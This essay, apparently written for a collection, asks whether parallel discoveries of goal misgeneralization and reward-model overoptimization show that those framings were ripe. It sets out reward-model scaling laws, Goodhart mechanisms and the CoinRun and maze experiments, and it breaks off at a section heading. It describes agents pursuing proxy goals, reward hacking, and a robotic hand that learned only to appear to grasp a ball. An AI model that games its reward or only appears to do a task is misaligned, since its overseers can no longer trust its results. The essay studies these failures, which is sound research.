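# Simultaneous discovery of AI-risk framings: does it show that they were ripe?

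## The question, and the notions it rests on

Simultaneous discovery, in which two or more people reach the same finding independently and at about the same time, occurs throughout the history of science. Research on how AI systems go wrong has produced some apparent cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) described AI agents that kept their skills in new surroundings but used them to pursue the wrong goal. About 17 months later, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described what looks like the same failure in a wider range of systems.

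Another cluster of papers concerns reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people will prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train a second model, but if they optimize for those scores too heavily, the second model's outputs get worse by the standard the developers actually care about. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported this effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* in September 2020. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) derived a similar effect in a mathematical model, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in October 2022.

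An idea is ripe if someone will probably find it soon, given the knowledge, tools and people at hand. Simultaneous discovery might suggest that these ideas were ripe by 2020 or 2021. If researchers could tell that an idea was ripe before anyone had found it, they might be able to work out which kinds of failure they were about to notice and start studying them early. That would be very useful, because ideas of this sort come to organize whole lines of work. For instance, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal misgeneralization as one of the two general ways that training an AI to maximize reward could leave it with aims its makers did not intend.

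### How the systems in question learn

Langosco and colleagues worked with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that depends on what happens, and gradually changes so that it collects more reward. The designers choose the reward, intending it to capture what they want the system to do.

One of their environments was CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that simply went right would have earned the same reward. Going right was a proxy for getting the coin, meaning that it tracked the real objective closely enough in training to stand in for it. When the researchers put the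 coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. Moving the coin is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it later encounters.

Nobody can write down a reward for "a good summary" in the way one can for a coin. Stiennon and colleagues got round this by learning the reward from people. They collected pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and hired people to pick the better one. From these choices they trained a reward model, which gives any summary a score. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries that score well. For a post *x* and a summary *y*, the quantity they maximized was

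r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model assign to that summary, and β sets how much the second term counts. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Part of its purpose is to stop the language model from wandering off into text unlike anything the reward model saw in its own training.

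People preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such references. But the reward model's score is still a proxy, a guess at what people would choose, and people do not entirely agree. On a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Gao and colleagues connect the resulting problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They call it overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the true objective gets worse.

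### Framings, results, terms and remedies

A framing is a way of picking out and describing a kind of AI failure so that researchers know what to look for. Goal misgeneralization and overoptimization are two examples.

The goal misgeneralization framing distinguishes one kind of failure from two similar ones. An agent may do badly in a new situation because its skills have broken down, as with Shah and colleagues' example of an agent that gets stuck near the edge of the map when they turn its view upside down. Or it may do badly because the designers rewarded the wrong thing, which the field calls specification gaming. In goal misgeneralization, the reward was right and the agent keeps its skills, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Someone without this framing could classify the CoinRun agent's low score as poor generalization. With the framing, the same person would ask which goal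 the agent's behaviour fits, and would look for other environments in which pursuing a proxy leads to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal.

A framing is easy to confuse with the things published alongside it. The paper by Langosco and colleagues has an example of each.

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, which is a result that another team can check by repeating the experiment. A single experiment like this does not confirm or refute a framing. A framing can be more or less useful, and it can apply to many cases or to hardly any.

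The term for a framing can change while the framing stays the same. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version, then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. A search for the newer term would miss the earlier version.

One framing can support very different remedies. Langosco and colleagues tried varying the training levels. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also leaves the reward unchanged, but it changes what training aims at. Instead of maximizing average reward over the training levels, the system tries to minimize its regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got, in whichever levels make that gap largest. The reasoning is that regret is high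 in levels where the proxy and the real goal diverge, so this training gives those levels weight even if they are rare. In the paper's grid-world experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than the standard one, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

Two groups can share a framing without sharing a result or a remedy. They can also use the same term to mean different things. It is harder to tell whether a framing was ripe than whether a result was, because no experiment can be rerun to settle whether two framings are the same.

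### Multiples, singletons and the lone genius

Most of the vocabulary for simultaneous discovery comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he used "multiples" for discoveries that two or more scientists make independently. They need not be simultaneous; a scientist who unknowingly repeats a decades-old finding also produces a multiple. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or group has made.

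Natural selection is the clearest example of a multiple discovery. Charles Darwin had written an essay on the theory in 1844 and was well into a long book on it when, in June 1858, he received a letter from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace setting out essentially the same theory. Darwin's friends presented extracts from his essay together with Wallace's paper at the Linnean Society in London on July 1.

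In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 simultaneous discoveries, among them calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), the telephone (Bell and Gray) and sunspots (four observers in 1611). Their article was titled "Are Inventions Inevitable?" According to Merton, the hypothesis that they are, or nearly so, became firmly established among sociologists from then on. He also noticed that the hypothesis was itself a multiple discovery, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein were among the many people who had noticed simultaneous discoveries and drawn much the same conclusion from them.

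Merton went further than the lists do. In a 1961 paper, which the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes at length, he argued that singletons were the leftover cases in need of a special explanation, and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," including those that look like singletons. He based this partly on the case of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished at his death, so that other people had to make them again. He also argued that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which makes most sense if they believe that someone else is close behind. On this view, as the historian John Hedley Brooke puts it, singletons are "merely forestalled multiples." Once a discovery is published and well known, nobody has any reason to make it again, and the rivals who would have made it go unrecorded.

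In Merton's view, multiples occur because discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. This report uses a similar but slightly weaker notion of ripeness, which requires only that a discovery be likely to happen soon.

The opposing view, often called the heroic theory, credits the main advances in science to exceptional individuals. It holds that without Newton or Darwin, their theories would never have appeared, or not for a very long time. Multiples are a problem for this view, because in those cases someone else did make the same discovery. Merton still thought genius mattered. He thought a great scientist was someone whose discoveries would otherwise have required many lesser scientists, each finding a part. The dispute continues. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and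 Wu, 2025) defends the core of Merton's position with citation data from over 40 million journal articles.

People also disagree about what a multiple is evidence *of*, and Brooke describes two readings. On one, enough facts have accumulated that the new theory is the obvious inference, and any competent person who looks will draw it. On the other, the discoverers have been shaped by the same surroundings. Darwin and Wallace each remembered Thomas Malthus's work on population at a critical moment, and *Vestiges*, an anonymous bestseller of 1844, had already made evolution a topic of public discussion. Neither man copied the other, but these shared influences were a common cause that could lead both to the same idea. Both readings give genius a smaller role, but they differ on whether the coincidence reflects the state of the evidence or what Victorian naturalists were reading.

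### The argument from coincidence to prediction

The argument that simultaneous papers on AI risk show their framings were predictable has six steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. *The groups found the same framing.* This is wrong if the papers share only a word or a broad worry, and a researcher who followed one would look for different failures from a researcher who followed the other.

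2. *They found it independently.* Independence means reaching an idea without learning it from the other discoverer, and it comes in degrees. The step fails if one group had read or talked to the other before forming the idea, and it weakens if both took the idea from a common cause such as an earlier paper or an adviser.

3. *The coincidence is more than chance would give.* If many groups publish many framings every year, some pairs will match even though no particular framing was especially likely to appear, and then the match needs no further explanation.

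4. *So the framing was ripe.* This does not follow if something other than ripeness explains the coincidence equally well, or if many capable people had been looking for the same thing and missed it.

5. *What is ripe can be foreseen.* A finding is foreseeable if a competent person could have stated it before anyone made it. The step fails if people can be on the verge of a finding without being able to say what it will be, much as a dozen locksmiths may each be about to open a safe whose contents none of them could list.

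6. *So framings become predictable once the right systems or results exist.* These are enabling conditions, things without which nobody could have made the finding, or not cheaply. For Langosco and colleagues one of them was Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games that includes CoinRun and that they adapted for nearly all their experiments. The conclusion fails if such conditions are recognizable only in hindsight, or if they are present for so many possible framings that they do not single out the one that comes next.

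The first three steps are claims about what happened, and readers can check them against papers, dates and acknowledgements. If any of them is false in a given case, that case is no longer evidence for ripeness, but it isn't evidence against ripeness either. A framing with one discoverer may have been just as ripe as a framing with two, and Merton would say it usually was.

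## When two groups have found the same thing: reward-model overoptimization

The first step of that argument holds that the groups found the same framing. "The same" could mean several things here. Two groups might share:

- an observation: both saw the same thing happen
- an explanation: both gave the same account of why it happened
- a quantitative law: both arrived at the same equation relating the same quantities, even if they measured different values for its constants
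- a warning: both concluded that this kind of failure could do serious harm in future systems

Finding the same law is a much bigger coincidence than making the same observation, because two equations can differ in many ways. But these grades of sameness don't follow a strict order. People can share a warning without having observed anything, and they can agree on an equation while disagreeing about why it holds. So a claim that two groups made the same discovery can be true at one grade and false at another. Historians of physics have been arguing about a case like this since 1970.

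### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

Energy conservation means that energy can change form, for instance from motion to heat, while the total stays constant. In 1959 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that 12 people had each grasped an essential part of this idea within a few decades. Four of them stated it between 1842 and 1847, and they had very different jobs. *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy* lists Robert Mayer as a physician on a Dutch ship, James Joule as a Manchester brewer turned physicist, Ludvig Colding as an engineer in Copenhagen, and Hermann Helmholtz as a surgeon in the Prussian army.

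Kuhn credited these four with both a general principle and numerical applications of it. The other eight had less, as the passages quoted in Kipnis (2014), *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, show. Sadi Carnot and three others held only that heat and mechanical work convert into each other, and calculated a rate of exchange. Michael Faraday, Justus von Liebig and two others wrote of a single "force" that takes electrical, thermal and other forms and can't be created or destroyed, but Kuhn credited them with no such calculation. Carnot's finding and Liebig's hardly overlap. Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, points out that Kuhn called the 12 "pioneers" rather than discoverers because their ideas diverged so much.

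In a 1970 reply whose title ended "A Case of Simultaneous Discovery?", Yehuda Elkana argued that the supposed discoverers of energy conservation had worked on different problems and reached different results. A group in England studied how efficiently one kind of mechanical power converts into another, and showed that heat is a kind of motion. A mostly German group started from the source of animals' body heat and from philosophical questions about what nature conserves. Helmholtz's mathematical principle came out of the second group's work. The historian Kenneth Caneva later concluded that Colding had no concept of energy or of its conservation, which would remove one of Kuhn's four leading discoverers.

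People could agree on an experimental result and still disagree about what it showed. In 1845 Joule used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in a container of water, measured how much the water warmed up, and concluded that the motion had turned into heat. Bowler and Morus (2020) describe in *The Conservation of Energy* how Faraday accepted that a given loss of heat always went with the same amount of motion, but denied that one had turned into the other. Both men believed in the "conservation of force", but Faraday thought that converting a force would amount to destroying it, and that no natural process could destroy a force that God had created. He insisted that Joule revise the conclusion of a paper on the subject.

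The numbers differed too. Joule estimated that warming a pound of water by 1°F takes as much work as 890 pounds deliver in falling one foot. Mayer estimated that warming water by 1°C takes as much work as an equal weight delivers in falling about 365 metres. In Mayer's units, Joule's figure is about 488 metres, a third higher. (The modern value is about 427.) Joule and Mayer still seem to have found the same law, because both held that heat and work exchange at a fixed rate and disagreed only about the rate.

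Elkana's objection works well against the claim that 12 people discovered energy conservation, but less well against the narrower claim that several people found a fixed conversion rate between heat and work. Whether they found it independently is a separate question. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, reports that virtually all the pioneers had contact with some of the others or knew of their work. A finding described vaguely enough will have a dozen discoverers, and that number falls to one as the description becomes more precise. Anyone counting multiple discoveries should therefore first decide how similar two findings must be to count as the same.

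Katzir thinks historians also mixed up two kinds of contribution. Some people used an energy-like argument to solve a particular problem, while others set out to state a general law. Similarly, some researchers working on reward models ran into overoptimization while building something else, and others set out to study it.

### The overoptimization papers, 2020–2022

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the effect while testing their summarizer. They trained several versions against one early reward model, varying the penalty β so that some were optimized more heavily than others, and then asked people to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With more, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

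*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, came out in the proceedings of the 2020 NeurIPS conference and went online in February 2021. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. In the paper's example, a company that runs a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

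The best possible outcome is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only ad revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14. If diversity and well-being started high, total utility rises and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a curve of this shape.

They also prove two general results. The first is that if the optimization converges, every attribute the objective omits ends at its minimum. The second requires, roughly, that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays above a given level. If that condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any chosen level.

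In 2022 other groups met the problem in other settings. In January Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which covers varied reinforcement-learning environments. According to Gao and colleagues, Pan's group found phase transitions, or abrupt changes, in some of them. In April Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described training a general assistant from human feedback. During training they collected fresh feedback and trained new reward models on it, which limits overoptimization.

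In September, Joar Skalse and three co-authors defined a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarize the group's theorem as showing that a nontrivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies (ways of behaving) in the same order as the true reward does. So almost any imperfect proxy can go wrong, though the theorem doesn't show how soon or how badly.

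In October 2022, Gao and colleagues described overoptimization as an effect "frequently observed, but not carefully measured". They blamed the cost of human judgments. Drawing an accurate curve takes many measurements, each of which requires a large number of comparisons.

### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it

They solved this by replacing human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They defined an answer's true quality as the score this "gold" model gave it. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as better, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

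They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any further training.

One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy gave its top score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, the winner was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, so the researchers averaged over many of them. (With 30,000 answers the winner was a definition of a pothole, and it had a higher gold score than the sponge, which is a reminder that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment.)

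To put different amounts of optimization on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the log ratio that appears in Stiennon and colleagues' penalty term. For best-of-n sampling nobody needs to measure it, because there is a formula, with natural logarithms:

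KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of this quantity, d = √KL. They found that the average gold score R, measured from a starting point of zero, followed one equation for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α determines the early gains and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors pull the score back down. Both coefficients depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it.

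For example, with the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. With these coefficients, someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would see the curve level off but would have no direct evidence that it ever turns down.

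This is why Gao and colleagues' next test matters. They had chosen the best-of-n equation using only data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the equation predicted the results well. This was a prediction made before anyone had collected the data, and few papers in this area contain one. The extension is smaller than it sounds, though, because choosing among 60 times as many answers increases d by only about 30%. The evidence for reinforcement learning is a bit weaker. They fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen the later parts when they picked the equation.

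The reinforcement-learning equation is also rougher. It can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers tried alternatives without this flaw, but one extrapolated substantially worse and another needed an extra constant. After peaking, the true score returns to zero at twice the peak's distance d under the best-of-n equation, and at about 2.7 times the peak's distance under the reinforcement-learning equation.

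Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak score for a given proxy. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization and, to the researchers' surprise, overoptimized by about the same amount as a smaller one.

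They also found that, in their setup, strengthening the drift penalty that Stiennon and colleagues had relied on did not improve the gold score at a given distance, but only made training stop earlier along the same curve. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The biggest limitation is the gold model. It lets the experiment measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people really want. People can choose an answer that only looks good. In a 2017 experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to only appear to grasp a ball.

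### Goodhart's law, and why the curve turns down

Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, has several authors. Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin (1996), and many of the ideas behind it to Donald Campbell's "Reforms as Experiments" (1969) and Charles Goodhart's paper on British monetary management (1975). These writers shared something like an observation or a warning. The adage contains no equation and doesn't explain why the measure fails.

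In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues used their scheme to interpret the curves. The simplest mechanism is regressional Goodhart, which is just noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus an independent error Z. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for real quality and partly for lucky errors. If both X and Z follow a bell curve, and x̂ is the proxy score, the expected true score is

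E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. If both averages are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true score of 2, and an answer with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true score of 3. The proxy exaggerates, but a higher proxy score still goes with a higher true score, because the fraction is always positive. So noise of this kind can make optimization disappointing but can't make it harmful.

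Since the measured curves do turn down, either the errors break these assumptions or there is another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy may then keep scoring longer answers higher, even past the point where extra length adds nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, and they interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness.

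Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case selecting for length yields padding. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like noise. In the last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, a system actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that the equations might fail for models that could.

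### What later researchers kept and changed

Other researchers quickly adopted the experimental design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same setup of a large gold model and smaller proxies to test combining several reward models as a remedy, instead of relying on one. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic the same year, writing in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

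In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. They found a rise and fall there too, so the downturn doesn't depend on having a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies Gao and colleagues' fitted curve to such methods, again using a gold model for evaluation. It proposes a training method that keeps KL low and avoids overoptimization even when the explicit penalty is weak.

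Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, re-examined the law in September 2026. They kept its early part, in which the true score rises in proportion to √KL, and gave a theoretical reason for it. In their model, optimizing a language model is like picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and KL for best-of-n sampling is roughly log n − 1, so the gain can grow only about as fast as the square root of KL. They trace this part of the law to a 2016 paper by Daniel Russo and James Zou on selection bias in data analysis, which predates the reward-model work.

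Their analysis also accounts for the amount of data. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows like the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Once log M is the limit, a larger budget adds nothing. Their theory therefore gives a ceiling, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a decline. The two results are compatible because the ceiling applies to the best possible use of the data, and a real proxy can do worse.

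They tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and did very slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M. Either way, the peak score rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Like Gao and colleagues, they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

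### What the groups had in common

At the level of observation, overoptimization looks like a multiple discovery. Stiennon and colleagues saw people's approval rise and then fall as optimization went on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived a rise and fall, and Gao and colleagues describe the curves in that paper's toy environments as "very similar" to their own. It is a little generous to call the two 2020 findings the same observation, since one came from human judgments and the other from equations. The abrupt transitions that Pan and colleagues found fit less well, because someone who expects sudden jumps would monitor a system differently from someone who expects a smooth curve.

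Gao and colleagues already knew about the effect they were measuring, so they don't count as another discoverer of it. They cite all five earlier papers. They worked at the same company as Stiennon's team and took the KL formula for best-of-n sampling from an appendix to that team's paper. They also thank one of its authors, Jeff Wu, for discussion and feedback. Their gold model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project whose authors included Wu, Schulman and Hilton.

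The two groups explain overoptimization differently. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the objective leaves out things that people care about, and the optimizer drains resources from them. In Gao and colleagues' account, the proxy has learned from a limited range of examples and becomes inaccurate outside it. Gao and colleagues see a resemblance, in that both proxies ignore some relevant feature, but a designer would check what the objective omits under the first account and how far the outputs have moved from the reward model's training data under the second. The remedies are more alike. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, a person who keeps updating the proxy can gain from the robot's work. Gao and colleagues estimate from their equation that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would raise the final score by βd log k.

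Almost everyone shares the warning about optimizing a misspecified objective, so it is poor evidence of anything that happened around 2020. Aouad and colleagues trace it to an article that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960. The idea did not become ripe when OpenAI trained a summarizer, because people had already been voicing it for 60 years.

The measured law looks like a singleton. The two later papers described above that deal with the shape of the curve both start from Gao and colleagues' version. The early √KL rise has a precedent in Russo and Zou's work, but the fitted equations for the decline come only from Gao and colleagues. Merton would reply that publication removed everyone else's reason to look, and a rival measurement could also be unpublished inside a company. (Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that one of their results contradicts other internal findings.)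 A second discovery might also be hard to recognize. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues rejected an alternative that replaces log d with a small power of d, but the two curves are nearly the same over the range they measured. If another team had published that version, historians could argue about whether it was the same law, much as they have argued about Joule and Mayer.

Establishing a framing takes less than establishing a law. Under the overoptimization framing, researchers should keep checking the true objective while they optimize the proxy, and expect the two to diverge at some point. Either of the 2020 papers was enough to suggest that. This case therefore passes the first step of the argument, but only at the grade of observation, where coincidence is least surprising.

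## When two groups are independent: goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization looks like a more promising case of independent discovery than overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues already knew about when they set out to measure it. The people who first published on goal misgeneralization in 2021 met through AI Safety Camp, which brings people together for research projects. The 2022 paper had seven authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The two papers had no authors in common.

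That is weak evidence of independence, though, because people can pass on an idea without ever writing a paper together.

### Degrees of independence

From most to least independent, two groups that publish the same idea may have had:

- no contact and no shared source: neither knew of the other's work, and no earlier text or person gave both of them a substantial part of the idea
- shared literature: they weren't in touch, but both had read work that contained part of the idea
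- shared advisers or draft readers: someone discussed the idea with both groups, or advised one while belonging to the other
- a direct debt: one group knew what the other had found and built on it

Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus. Complete independence is rare within a single field, because people go to the same conferences and read the same papers.

Two groups are independent if each formed its idea without prior contact with the other. A team that finds a rival's paper after finishing its experiments and adds a citation still counts as independent. This is hard to check from published documents. An acknowledgement can prove that two groups talked, but groups may also talk without acknowledging it, and few papers record when anyone first had the idea.

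The parts of a paper may also have different origins. A researcher can take a concept from a colleague, think of an experiment alone, and borrow the name from someone else. For goal misgeneralization, it helps to ask separately where the concept, the definitions, the experiments and the name came from.

### Two definitions

The 2021 paper has two main versions. Koch, Langosco and colleagues released the first, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as a preprint in May 2021. The second appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, with Langosco as first author and "goal misgeneralization" in the title.

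The preprint informally defines an objective robustness failure. Developers train an agent to maximize a reward R, then put it in an environment that has changed. The failure occurs if the agent now gets little reward because it still acts capably but "appears to optimize a different objective", R′.

Identifying goal misgeneralization requires a criterion for when a system has an objective. Any behaviour maximizes the objective "do exactly what this agent does", so without some restriction every failure would count as goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. The agent need not explicitly represent the goal.

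For the ICML version, Langosco and colleagues turned this into a calculation, using a method that Laurent Orseau and two co-authors had published in 2018 under the title "Agents and Devices". It compares two explanations of a sequence of actions τ. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some goal R. On the other, it is a device d that follows a fixed rule from what it observes to what it does. Each explanation is an average over many possibilities, weighted by how likely each one was beforehand (η):

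agent: p(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R)

device: p(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d)

A trained system shows goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

To illustrate the method, Langosco and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which any accessible square could be the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system takes 20 steps towards one corner, and that each step has a probability of 0.9 if the system wants to reach that corner. The whole path then has a probability of about 0.12. The corner is one of up to 400 possible goals, so we divide by 400, which leaves about 0.0003. A device choosing at random among four moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion tries. Some devices would predict the path better, which narrows the gap, but a long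 and efficient route to one place is usually good evidence for a goal.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't depend on reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if a small amount of tuning would get it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of a model in a new setting:

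1. It is capable of what the intended goal requires.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They also cite Dennett as an inspiration, and they describe their definition of capability as provisional.

Only Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model could have pursued the intended goal. This matters in one of their own tests, where they repeated the CoinRun experiment and then made the coin invisible. An agent that runs skilfully to the end of the level and misses the invisible coin seems to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it acts in a goal-directed way and gets a low reward. Shah and colleagues would instead call this a failure of capability, because no quick tuning could teach the agent to aim for something it can't see.

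The two definitions classify such cases differently, but researchers using either one would run much the same test. They would vary something that had stayed constant in training and see whether the system still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. These two papers therefore share an account of what goes wrong as well as an observation, which is more than the overoptimization papers shared.

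### The experiments with games

Koch and colleagues listed three conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, some proxy has to track the reward in training, and that proxy has to stop tracking it later. The first two conditions hold for almost any realistic task. The outcome then depends on which of the available goals the learning process favours. Koch and colleagues expected it to favour a proxy that is simpler, easier to predict or more common than the real goal.

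For most of the experiments, they trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a game from the Procgen suite. When they randomized the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent ran past the coin roughly a third as often, judging from their chart. They also tried 3, 6 and 11%, and separately counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck, since those are failures of skill.

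The original CoinRun agent could have learned either of two proxies, "reach the wall at the end of the level" or "move right". Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through it in all 114 cases, which fits "move right" better. But the same network also estimates how much reward lies ahead, and that estimate responded strongly to the wall. So the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward seem to have learned different proxies.

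Two more experiments used mazes. In one, a piece of cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This result has the same weakness as the CoinRun result, because a position is very simple to learn and the agent may have just memorized a direction.

The other maze experiment removed position as a clue. In the preprint's version, the agent learned to find a yellow gem that could be anywhere in the maze, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star. In the ICML version, the agent preferred the matching colour to the matching shape in 89% of 102 trials of this kind of choice. Nothing in training made colour the right choice over shape, so designers who wanted an agent that collects gems would have got one that collects yellow things.

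In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

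This agent pursued a means to the reward as though it were the end, while still opening some chests. It would be hard to fit into the definition in *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on preventing the failure. That definition requires an agent to act as if it is maximizing the wrong reward both in training and afterwards.

If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can't know which of the two it is supposed to want, so one might object that this is unfair to the agents. Koch and colleagues agree that the agent can't know, and say that this is the problem. They compare it to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's observation in 2000, in work on inferring a person's goals from behaviour, that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same actions.

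### What DeepMind added

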